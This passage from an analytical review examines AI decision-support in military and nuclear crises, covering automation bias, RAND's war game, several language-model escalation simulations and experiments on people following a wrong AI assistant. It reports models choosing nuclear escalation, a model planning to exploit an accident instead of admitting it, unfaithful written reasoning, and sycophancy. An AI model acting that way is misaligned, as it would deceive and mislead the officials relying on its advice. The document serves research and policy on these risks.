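But a neighbour planning a surprise attack would try to make its preparations look like an exercise. If its deception raised the software's error rate for attack preparations from 10% to 60%, the chance of an attack after the same report would be about 14%, above the threshold, and distrust would be justified. To tell the two situations apart, the government needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as whether the neighbour has moved blood supplies and ammunition forward. It could also delay the strike and put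 its own forces on alert, though the neighbour might misread the alert.

### Distrust, delay and a rushed decision

People who distrust a warning may lose the time they need to respond to it. If a warning arrives 25 minutes before missiles land and orders take five minutes to carry out, a leader has 20 minutes to decide. If officers spend 15 of those minutes arguing about whether the software is reliable, only five remain, and the leader may make a hasty decision based on the output the officers distrusted. Horowitz cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate thought, and argues that time pressure pushes people towards intuitive judgement.

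CSET describes a related route to deliberate escalation. When conflict already seems close, a military discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems. Its leaders no longer know which of their critical forces would work or survive an attack, so they decide to act before the situation gets worse. It is reasonable for them to stop trusting the compromised system, but they could also wrongly assume that the intruder had reached other systems, or mistake espionage for the first step of an attack.

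Fear of a fast war can have the same effect without any intrusion. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that a country facing an opponent whose autonomous weapons fight at machine speed might turn to nuclear weapons sooner, because it fears losing before it can decide, and might let lower-ranking commanders launch without asking. But Horowitz's later article points out that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and very little time, so a faster defeat might not change them much.

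The best protection is to make waiting less dangerous. A country whose forces can survive a first attack does not have to decide in five minutes. Staff can also agree before a crisis how long they will spend checking a warning and what they will do if the check is inconclusive.

### When the other side sees intent

An opponent can usually see what happened but not the software involved. If a missile hits a ship, the ship's government has to decide whether the strike was ordered or resulted from a malfunction or an operator's mistake. If the two countries are hostile, it has reasons to suspect an order, and its own software may add to that suspicion. HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank, warns that AI-assisted targeting systems may misinterpret routine actions as hostile.

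In CSET's scenario for accidental escalation, one side uses AI in an offensive operation, or interferes with its opponent's AI, and causes failures it did not foresee. For example, a cyberattack meant to disable a radar might also disable a missile-warning network. The victim, unable to detect incoming missiles, would not know that the attacker had meant to disable only the radar.

Governments misread each other even without AI, though AI could add to such misunderstandings. A U.S. Department of Defense report (2014) describes a simulated war in which people played China, Japan and the United States. China deliberately avoided striking American assets, but did not realise that its other attacks were already enough to bring the United States into the war. The United States then struck the Chinese mainland, which crossed China's own red line. Each side had misjudged how the other would respond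 to its use of force.

An apology helps only if the opponent believes it, and a government that had attacked on purpose would also claim the attack was an accident. The claim is more credible if it comes with something a guilty government would be reluctant to offer, such as the system's records or a halt to similar operations. Ashley Deeks, a law professor writing in Erskine's collection, recommends openness about reviews of AI errors. She also warns that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error, so blaming the software could make matters worse.

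Preventing accidents is easier than explaining them, and fewer collisions would mean fewer incidents to misinterpret. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the United States and China extend existing air and maritime safety rules to uncrewed craft (CNAS 2024). Breaking Defense reports that experts in a CNAS war game thought the rules were worth adopting even if China rejected or broke them.

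### RAND's war game

RAND used a war game to explore how the speed of machines might affect a crisis, for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. People made the political decisions and chose how much freedom to give their machines.

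Players showed resolve by switching a system to a more autonomous mode, which suggested that it would respond to an attack even if its owners hesitated. This also removed the pause in which a person could call off the response, and the researchers found that machine speed then led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Huh Wong, the lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The fighting killed people, and she says the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Her team had wondered whether robots might instead destroy each other without anyone caring.

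A threat to use autonomous weapons can fail to deter if either side misjudges how the weapons will behave. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes a hypothetical naval blockade by autonomous vessels that will fire on anything that comes too close. The blockade is most stable when the vessels behave predictably and the approaching fleet knows it. If the fleet does not know whether the vessels will fire, it may sail on and trigger an attack that neither government wanted. If the defenders have not tested the vessels properly, they may not know what the vessels will do either.

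The game shows that such a sequence is possible, but not how likely it is. An event with a 5% chance can happen the first time anyone plays, so one escalation in one game is compatible with almost any probability. Even if seven of ten independent games escalated, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of escalation would be roughly 35% to 93%, and it would apply only to games with the same scenario, the same rules and similar players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also treat single games as anecdotes and call for researchers to run controlled games many times.

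RAND's game also had no comparison group. Players in the 2014 simulation escalated by surprise without any AI, so RAND's players might have done so without it too. To isolate the effect of machine speed, researchers would have to run the same scenario with and without fast machines and randomly assign players to each version. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 with a design closer to this. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, and the players had at least ten years of national security experience.

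RAND's evidence applies only indirectly to decision-support systems, because the machines in its game could act without human approval. The finding applies to decision support to the extent that people approve a system's recommendations without considering whether to reject them. Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory and recommend running games with more scenarios.

### Trust over a technology's life

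Horowitz argues that people are likely to over-rely on a technology at some points in its life and under-rely on it at others. The important factor is the gap between how well people think it works and how well it does.

In the first period, users' enthusiasm exceeds the system's performance. They might think a classifier is right 95% of the time when it is right 80% of the time, so they stop looking for errors. Horowitz calls this the automation bias period and considers it the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Accidents and disappointment then lower people's expectations while engineers keep improving the product. The classifier may now be right 97% of the time, but users who remember its failures estimate 85% and reject good advice. Horowitz calls this the trust gap. His historical example is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading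 rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. With more experience, users' trust becomes calibrated to the system's actual performance.

The danger is greatest when AI improves at a moderate pace, because a system can then be impressive enough to deploy but still have serious faults. If AI improves very slowly, militaries will probably not field it. If it improves very quickly, engineers may fix the faults before they cause much harm.

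Horowitz calls the model notional, and not every technology follows it. Expectations of DVD players, for example, rose steadily as the product improved. Accidents can also turn an organisation against a technology altogether, so that its trust never becomes calibrated. Horowitz also accepts that slightly too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, as a guard against automation bias.

The model is more convincing for systems that people use every day than for those built for rare emergencies. Calibration requires feedback, and an officer who watches for nuclear attacks gets almost none about real ones. "Actual performance" also varies with conditions. A target classifier may be excellent in peacetime and poor once an enemy starts to deceive it, so well-calibrated users could become over-reliant on the first day of a war without changing their opinion of the system. A major software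 update could have the same effect, because their experience would be with the old version.

The survey evidence Horowitz cites, from his aircraft experiment with Kahn, is indirect because it compares people with different AI backgrounds at one point in time rather than tracking how their trust changes as a technology matures.

### Could decision support calm a crisis?

Some features that worry critics could also make a crisis safer. Software that recognises a missile launch two minutes sooner gives a leader two more minutes to think. Software can also take over work that overwhelms people, such as comparing altitude readings on the Vincennes. Tired, angry and badly trained people make lethal mistakes too, so the software should be compared with how people would perform without it. Horowitz adds that armed forces have reason to be careful with AI because they want equipment that works, and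 leaders because they want to keep control over nuclear weapons.

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, whose brief is also in Erskine's collection, go further and argue that AI could help leaders understand an opponent's fears. Leaders often miss the possibility that an opponent is acting out of insecurity which they themselves caused. AI might search large amounts of historical and current data and find patterns that point to fear rather than aggression. Wheeler and Holmes explore this through thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983. The cases illustrate the idea but do not test it well, because historians now have records from both sides, while software in 1983 would have had only what Western intelligence had collected.

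James Johnson, then at the Middlebury Institute's James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that AI-enabled decision support will be fundamentally destabilising because it replaces human empathy, creativity and intuition. Much of the disagreement is about how leaders would use the software, so neither side can settle it by describing what the software can do. Johnson expects it to replace human judgement, whereas Wheeler and Holmes want it to supplement judgement and direct contact between leaders, and warn against relying on it too much.

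Each argument depends on conditions that a government could check, at least in part:

| | Decision support is more likely to widen a crisis if | It is more likely to calm a crisis if |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Commanders use it to attack sooner | Leaders use it to check evidence and talk to the opponent |
| Accuracy | The system fails in unfamiliar conditions and its users cannot tell | It does better than unaided people in a crisis, and users know where it fails |
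| Purpose | It proposes attacks or predicts the opponent's intentions | It exposes false alarms or helps forces avoid an attack |
| Opponent | The opponent fears that the system will find its nuclear forces | The opponent is confident that it could still retaliate |

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to adopt risky automation depends mostly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure its nuclear forces would survive gains little from such automation, while one that fears losing them may accept unreliable software to respond faster. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could be more tempted than the United States, though he regards this as a prediction that has yet to be tested. If he is right, a country that gets better at tracking a rival's missiles may push that rival into relying on software it would otherwise have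 considered too dangerous.

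## Language models as advisers in crises

In RAND's war game, people chose how much freedom to give their machines. In other simulations, large language models make the choices. Armed forces have begun to use these models in planning, as with Claude inside Maven. To judge whether such a model could mislead a government, it helps to separate how the model acts when it plays a national leader, what it recommends to a person who will decide, and what that person then does. Most simulations test only the first of these.

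### Fluent answers to almost any question

A staff officer can ask a language model whether an enemy general is bluffing, whereas an aircraft classifier can return only the labels its designers gave it. The model will answer in the same fluent prose it uses for questions it handles well. If the officer asks why a neighbouring army has closed a bridge, the model can list plausible reasons whether or not its data contain anything about the bridge, and nothing in the reply shows which parts are guesses.

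The model's explanations may not help, because the reasons it writes down may not be what produced its answer. Some researchers therefore make a model write its reasoning first. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran simulated nuclear crises in which each model had to assess the situation and forecast its opponent's move before choosing its own. This order prevents the model from inventing a justification after the choice, but it might have made the same choice whatever it had written. Payne found evidence both for and against a link between the written reasoning and the choice. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below the limit on escalation that it described in its reasoning, whereas GPT-5.2, in games without a deadline, described its worsening position accurately and kept choosing restraint. A more direct test would be to edit the written reasoning and see whether the decision changed.

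Small changes in a request can also change the advice. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested three OpenAI models on a crisis scenario near Taiwan, with and without a list of the president's priorities. The priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to an aircraft carrier group and avoid escalation. With the list, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often, so an official who added it to make the model's advice more cautious would have had the opposite effect.

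A model can also give different advice each time it is asked the same question, because developers usually let it choose at random among likely next words. If a model recommends an attack in 1% of runs, ten test runs will include no such recommendation about 90% of the time.

### Eight simulated countries, 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let language models govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries. The prompt described each country's history and goals, and presented the consequences of the model's actions as real. Every day the model wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning for each country, then chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model summarised the results.

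The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: one that began with an invasion, one that began with a cyberattack, and a "neutral" one with no initial attack. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all. A de-escalating action scored −2 points, an ordinary one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A country's escalation score for the day was the sum of its actions. The neutral scenario produced these averages:

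| Model | Escalation score per country per day | Non-violent escalations per run | Violent escalations per run | Nuclear actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 36.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 64.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 33.2 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

The score alone is a poor measure of danger because it adds up actions, so many small provocations can outweigh a few attacks. GPT-4 never attacked anyone, yet it scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat. The counts of violent and nuclear actions are more informative.

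All the models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. Escalation scores were higher on average at the end than at the beginning, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02. The paper calls this a 256% increase, but it is a 156% increase, because the final score is 256% of the first. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score also rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that could predict these jumps.

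GPT-4-Base behaved very differently from GPT-4. It had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. It once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues stress that developers don't offer such a model to the public, but they also cite research showing that users can remove a model's safety training fairly easily.

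The neutral scenario was not entirely neutral, because some countries had instructions to change the world order and others to preserve it. The researchers call their work a proof of concept. They suggest that the models escalated because the international relations literature in the training data covers how wars start more than how crises calm down, but they did not test this.

### Models and human experts in the same crisis

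To tell whether a model escalates more than people would, researchers need human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national-security experts, who formed 48 teams. They played advisers to the US president in a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, they recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they recommended a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

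GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games in every version of the test. In the main version, a single model wrote a discussion among all six members of a team, then stated the team's choices.

Of 21 possible actions, the study found no statistically significant difference between people and GPT-3.5 on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. With only 48 human teams, the study could easily have missed moderate differences, so these results don't establish that the models and people agreed. The models were not more aggressive in every respect. In the first move, they were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts is stronger than the study's own conclusion that they "can be".

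Writing out a discussion before deciding made the models choose more aggressive actions. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the human teams. Lamparth and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were not simply justifying a choice already made. The result shows that writing the discussion affected the choice, but not that the arguments in the discussion caused the change.

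The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to discuss their differences. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to the team's choices. A president who asked one of these models to simulate a debate among six advisers would therefore have heard the same opinion six times. The advisers' agreement would have added almost no evidence, much like the agreement between NORAD screens in 1979.

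### Nuclear crises with newer models, 2026

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The 30 available actions were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne assigned each action a number that the models could not see, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

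Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself:

| Model | Reached limited nuclear use or higher | Reached a threat to destroy cities or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Payne writes that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games (95%). That figure may be too high, because the category covers every action from 450 upwards, including a threat to destroy cities (850) and a final warning (950). A game in which a player made such a threat without using a nuclear weapon would still count.

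GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times through the game's accident rule. Each action at nuclear levels had a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder, to simulate a malfunction or an unauthorised act. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. According to some of the paper's footnotes, it chose all-out war, but the main text repeatedly states that it did not. Its two choices were one and three steps below all-out war, so an accident could have raised either to that level. Only Gemini chose all-out war. Claude never reached it, but a model with a 10% chance of reaching it in each game would still have about a 23% chance of avoiding it for 14 games.

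Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. The models could have admitted this in a public statement, but some planned to exploit the accident instead. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now probably overestimated its willingness to take risks, and that it could use this impression to secure its gains. A model that advised a government in this way would recommend against the quick admission that could keep an accident from widening a conflict.

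GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest actions was 175 without a deadline, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. It lost all four games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, results at least this lopsided would still occur about 6% of the time. The scenarios with deadlines also described different crises, some with higher stakes, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have misjudged how far it would escalate and expected a cautious adviser.

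### Rules, prompts and old models

The main objection to Payne's results is that his game encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. There was no negotiated settlement that both sides could count as a success. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out nuclear attacks in the same turn, so a player could launch one and win. None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne finds this alarming, but under these rules a concession would usually have lost territory.

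In one scenario, both leaders read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action, so a model that then used nuclear weapons was following its briefing. The models' stated reasons may also have come from their instructions. Gemini described its "intuitive and dramatic style" and its reputation for unpredictability as strategic tools, and Payne treats this as part of its strategic personality. But the profile of one leader already described him as unpredictable, dramatic and intuitive.

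Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under identical rules. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The models also largely kept their habits when they switched sides between games. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it does not show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons if the rules made nuclear war ruinous for both sides. To find out, researchers could vary the rules and have human experts play the same game.

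Rivera and colleagues defend prompts that contain goals and a history of rivalry on different grounds. They argue that any government using a model in a crisis would give it similar information, so a test without it would be less realistic. This is a fair reason to include goals and history, but it justifies telling the model that hesitation means annihilation only if a real official would do the same. Frightened officials might, which is a reason to test prompts both with and without that warning.

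The models' age also matters. Rivera and Lamparth used models from 2023 and 2024, and Payne expected newer versions to replace his soon. GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5 in Rivera's simulations, but the nuclear escalation in Payne's games is a reason not to assume that newer models are always less violent. The two games had different rules, so comparing their results cannot establish a trend. Both teams have published their code, so others can test later models in the same games.

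### From playing a leader to advising one

A model that plays a leader in a simulated crisis must choose one action, while an adviser can offer several, describe what is uncertain and recommend waiting for more information. A model that plays a leader well won't necessarily give good advice, and one that plays recklessly might still warn a real president against doing the same.

Lamparth's experiment comes closest to testing advice, because the teams made recommendations to a president. But the researchers told the models to imitate teams of people, so the results mainly show how well the models imitated them. To test advice, researchers would ask a model directly what an official should do, repeat the question many times in different words, and compare the answers with those of experts who had the same information.

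Leaders often ask advisers what an opponent will do next, so the forecasts in Payne's games are also relevant. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. That standard is lenient at the lower end of the escalation ladder. Limited border incursions are valued at 50 and all-out conventional war at 100, so a forecast of the first would count as accurate even if the opponent chose the second.

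The worst misses, those at least 200 points too low, were rarer and made up 6% to 11% of each model's forecasts. Some came at critical moments. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won. A leader who had received Claude's forecasts throughout such a game might have come to trust them just before the most important one turned out wrong. The opponents were other language models, so these figures don't measure how well any model would predict a human government's actions.

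### People with a wrong assistant

In the preprint *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School tested how people use an AI assistant's answers to logic and reasoning problems. Some participants worked alone, and others could choose to consult the assistant. About half of its answers were wrong.

According to The Evidence-Based Investor, participants accepted the wrong answers 73.2% of the time. They rejected the answer and solved the problem themselves in about one case in five, and in the rest they rejected it but still got the problem wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives an acceptance rate of 80%. The two figures may cover different experiments or sets of answers.

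When the assistant was wrong, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, much less than one might expect from the acceptance rate. Many of those who accepted a wrong answer would probably have failed without help, so accepting it did not make their result worse. It is more worrying that participants who used the assistant were 11.7 points more confident than those working alone, even though it was wrong about half the time.

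Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for this pattern, in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In an interview with Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, which takes over one operation while the person stays in charge of the reasoning. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Those who scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, consulted the assistant less and overruled it more often when it was wrong, according to *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026). In the same article, the researchers caution that such reliance is "not inherently irrational", since the system may be better than its user.

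The second experiment added time pressure. Shaw told Marketplace that participants had 30 seconds to answer each question, a limit that traditionally makes people rely more on intuition. When the assistant is optional, a time limit could increase reliance on it by leaving people less time to check its answers, or reduce reliance by leaving them less time to ask. In a crisis, staff may already have the model's assessment on their screens, in which case time pressure would only reduce checking.

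A later experiment used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People answered 27% of questions correctly on their own but only 9% with the model, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The share willing to admit that they did not know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people for good answers raised accuracy with the model to only 16% and admissions of ignorance to only 8%. Being less willing to admit ignorance could be especially dangerous in a crisis, where admitting it is often the reason to wait or look for another source.

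Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice far more often than the public (about 18%) or the West Point cadets (about 8%) did in the aircraft-identification experiments. One likely reason is that they could ask the assistant before forming a view, whereas the others had to answer first. The tasks also differed, and a language model can supply an argument along with its answer. Officers have more relevant knowledge than people solving unfamiliar puzzles, so neither set of rates can be applied directly to them.

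In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw suggests that researchers give participants a live assistant they are free to ignore, instead of showing them a hypothetical AI answer. Researchers could then record who consults the assistant, what they ask and whether they follow its answers. To test officers this way, researchers would need a realistic crisis in which they knew which of the model's answers were wrong.

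### Selective trust in a nuclear simulation

The European Leadership Network, a London-based group of current and former leaders, took a less controlled approach. Its report, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), describes a workshop in which strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and others worked through a nuclear crisis in a prototype simulation. The simulation included an AI-based decision-support tool that displayed warnings and predictions, but the report does not identify the tool as a language model.

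Each group played the same crisis three times. The first round had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and group discussion. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and disruption from cyberattacks. The third kept these and added software that warned players at points where bias might affect their decision, but did not recommend what to do.

Participants tended to welcome the AI's output when it matched what they already thought and disregard it when it did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. They noted that graphs and precise probabilities made a prediction look credible even when nobody knew how the system had produced it. One complained that "we didn't know what it was optimising for".

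The workshop is useful mainly as a source of hypotheses. Pogrebna and Paul report no error rates, and many of their observations are participants' views on how real leaders would behave. Because every group played the rounds in the same order, any improvement in the third round could have come from practice rather than from the warnings.

Selective trust would still be a serious problem if leaders behaved the same way, because it can make even a good adviser useless. Suppose a leader's own judgement on yes-or-no questions is right 60% of the time, and an independent model is right 80% of the time. They will agree in 56% of cases, and their shared answer will be right in about 86% of those. When they disagree, the leader will be right only 27% of the time. A leader who trusts the model only when it agrees will still be right 60% of the time overall, the same as without the model, but will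 feel more certain in more than half of all cases.

The result is worse if the model is not independent. Language models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to give users the answers they seem to want. If a leader's question reveals the answer she expects and the model repeats it, she and the model will always agree. She may believe that the shared answer has an 86% chance of being right, when the chance is still 60%.

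## Training, design and rules for appropriate reliance

A remedy for misplaced trust has to make people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If it only makes them more sceptical, they will also reject more correct advice. Proposed remedies for military decision-support systems include user training, changes to what the software displays, and rules about who must check what. Most of the experimental evidence comes from clinicians, students and members of the public, so it is more useful for showing how a remedy can work or backfire than for predicting its effect in a military headquarters.

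### Practising with failures

Training on system failures addresses over-reliance on a machine that usually works. Instructors plant realistic errors in an exercise, such as an outdated building record or a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile, so that operators learn what a failure looks like and what evidence would expose it. CSET recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular recertification of their units. *AI Decision Support Systems*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, recommends also training the commanders who rely on the output and the technicians who maintain the system.

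The evidence for training people to expect an aid's errors is indirect. People make fewer automation-bias errors with an erratic aid than with a consistent one, which suggests that seeing mistakes keeps them checking. The Army left a known misidentification problem out of its training for Patriot crews in Iraq. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but they were not randomly assigned to their education, so it may not explain the difference.

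Planted errors can also teach too much suspicion. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and training enables operators to catch three quarters of the errors. The benefit depends on how often they also reject right advice:

| Operator | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Trained, rejects 0.5% of right advice | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
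| Trained, rejects 2% of right advice | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

The operator in the last row makes more than twice as many mistakes as one who follows every recommendation without checking, but she may still be the better choice for approving air strikes. If wrongly attacking a building is ten times as bad as wrongly sparing one, her mistakes have a weighted total of 45, against 100 for the operator who never checks. For a crew defending a ship against missiles, rejecting correct advice could be the worse mistake. Exercises should therefore include surprising recommendations that turn out to be correct, and instructors should score both kinds of mistake.

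### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement first. An analyst might study a photograph, write down "barracks" or "school" and how sure she is, and only then see the software's label. This addresses the weak form of automation bias, in which people never look at the evidence.

People in the aircraft-identification experiments answered before seeing advice, and they followed wrong advice far less often than participants in the Wharton experiments, who could consult an assistant before forming a view. The order of steps can't explain the whole gap, because the tasks were too different. Answering first may also make people reluctant to change their answers. By a rough estimate, the public and the cadets in the aircraft experiments both rejected at least half of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. But every participant answered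 first, so the results don't show how much of this under-reliance came from doing so.

Recording a judgment before seeing the system's advice helps only if the person has some independent information. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none, and writing down a guess would have used up part of the one minute they had to decide. Staff preparing a list of buildings to attack have photographs, maps and usually more time. The recorded judgments would also let an armed force calculate over-reliance and under-reliance rates in exercises, where the instructors know which advice was wrong.

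### Showing data age and tested conditions

People who misjudge a system's limits need to know what it has checked and where it has worked. A target record could display the date of the last image, the date someone last verified the building's use, and a note that the software does not look for schools. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require a "model card" before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The card would describe the system's tests, training data, suitable uses and known failure modes. As an example, ARI says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well over Russia or Germany.

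In Erskine's collection, Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams of the Australian National University recommend documenting the responsibilities of the system and of the people working with it. With such a document, Centcom's staff could have known whether Maven or an analyst was supposed to look for outdated records. In the same collection, Ashley Deeks suggests contracts that require manufacturers to give the military good information about a system's training data and limits.

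General assurances seem to have little effect on behaviour. In the nine-country aircraft survey, describing an algorithm as extensively tested barely affected how often people changed their answers. A date beside a photograph is more specific and may work better, but the survey did not test this.

Warnings also have to be rare enough that staff keep paying attention to them. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 target records are old and that 10 of the old ones are wrong. If the software flags every old record, only 1.25% of its flags will be right, and hurried staff will learn to click past them. If it flags only old records where recent images show a change, it might flag 40 records, including eight of the 10 errors. One flag in five would then be right, though two errors would go unflagged. According to CNN, commanders bypassed repeated warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, so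 software that displays the age of data may also need a rule that a flagged target cannot proceed until someone has checked it.

### Confirmation from another source

Independent confirmation protects against errors from a single sensor or database. It has the best support from real incidents, because American officers used direct sensor data to recognise that the missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false.

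The second source must not share the first one's faults. In the earlier example, a warning system's alerts are right 9% of the time. Confirmation from an equally good and fully independent system would raise that figure to about 91%. If half of the first system's false alarms have a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, the figure is only about 16%. Under the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, AI is expected to corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Whether this helps depends on where the platforms get their data.

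Requiring confirmation can also cause under-reliance. If one sensor detects 99% of real missiles and a second, independent sensor detects 70%, a system that requires both to agree will miss about 31% of real attacks. It is safer to require confirmation only for irreversible actions and to allow precautions on a single warning.

### Explanations and friction

Explanations could in principle reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance by showing the bad reasons behind wrong advice and the good reasons behind right advice. The clinical studies found that explanations can make people reflect for longer, but can also make serious errors harder to spot.

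Explanations are most useful when they point to something the reader can check. An officer who reads "Military according to a 2013 record, last image seven years old" knows what to look up, whereas with "High confidence, consistent with naval activity" she has to trust the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep human-readable records of an AI system's reasoning and to buy systems whose records are faithful, meaning that they show what actually produced the answer. Investigators could use the records after a mistake even if operators had no time to read them during an operation. However, it is hard to establish that a record is faithful, and the evidence from Payne's nuclear games is mixed.

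Friction is an added step, such as a pause or a written justification, before someone can accept advice. It has to slow acceptance without slowing rejection. In the annotation experiment, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. A form that takes one click to approve a target and ten minutes to reject it would encourage over-reliance. Motivation alone has a limited effect on over-reliance. Even when researchers paid them for good answers, people using a model that was usually wrong were still much less accurate than people working alone.

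Friction also takes time, so the length of a pause matters. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might let someone stop an obvious mistake, but it would not have helped in most of the incidents described above, in which people had longer. The Tornado crew had about a minute, and the Israeli officer who described his checks of Lavender's names spent about 20 seconds on each. At five seconds each, 1,000 targets would take less than an hour and a half. Nobody can establish what a building is used for at that pace, so the time set aside has to be long enough for the check required.

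### Is a human approval step enough?

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (republished by NDTV). Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September 2026 told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research centres and a governance institute. Their testimony is informed argument, mostly from organisations that already favour stricter limits, and does not measure how officers behave.

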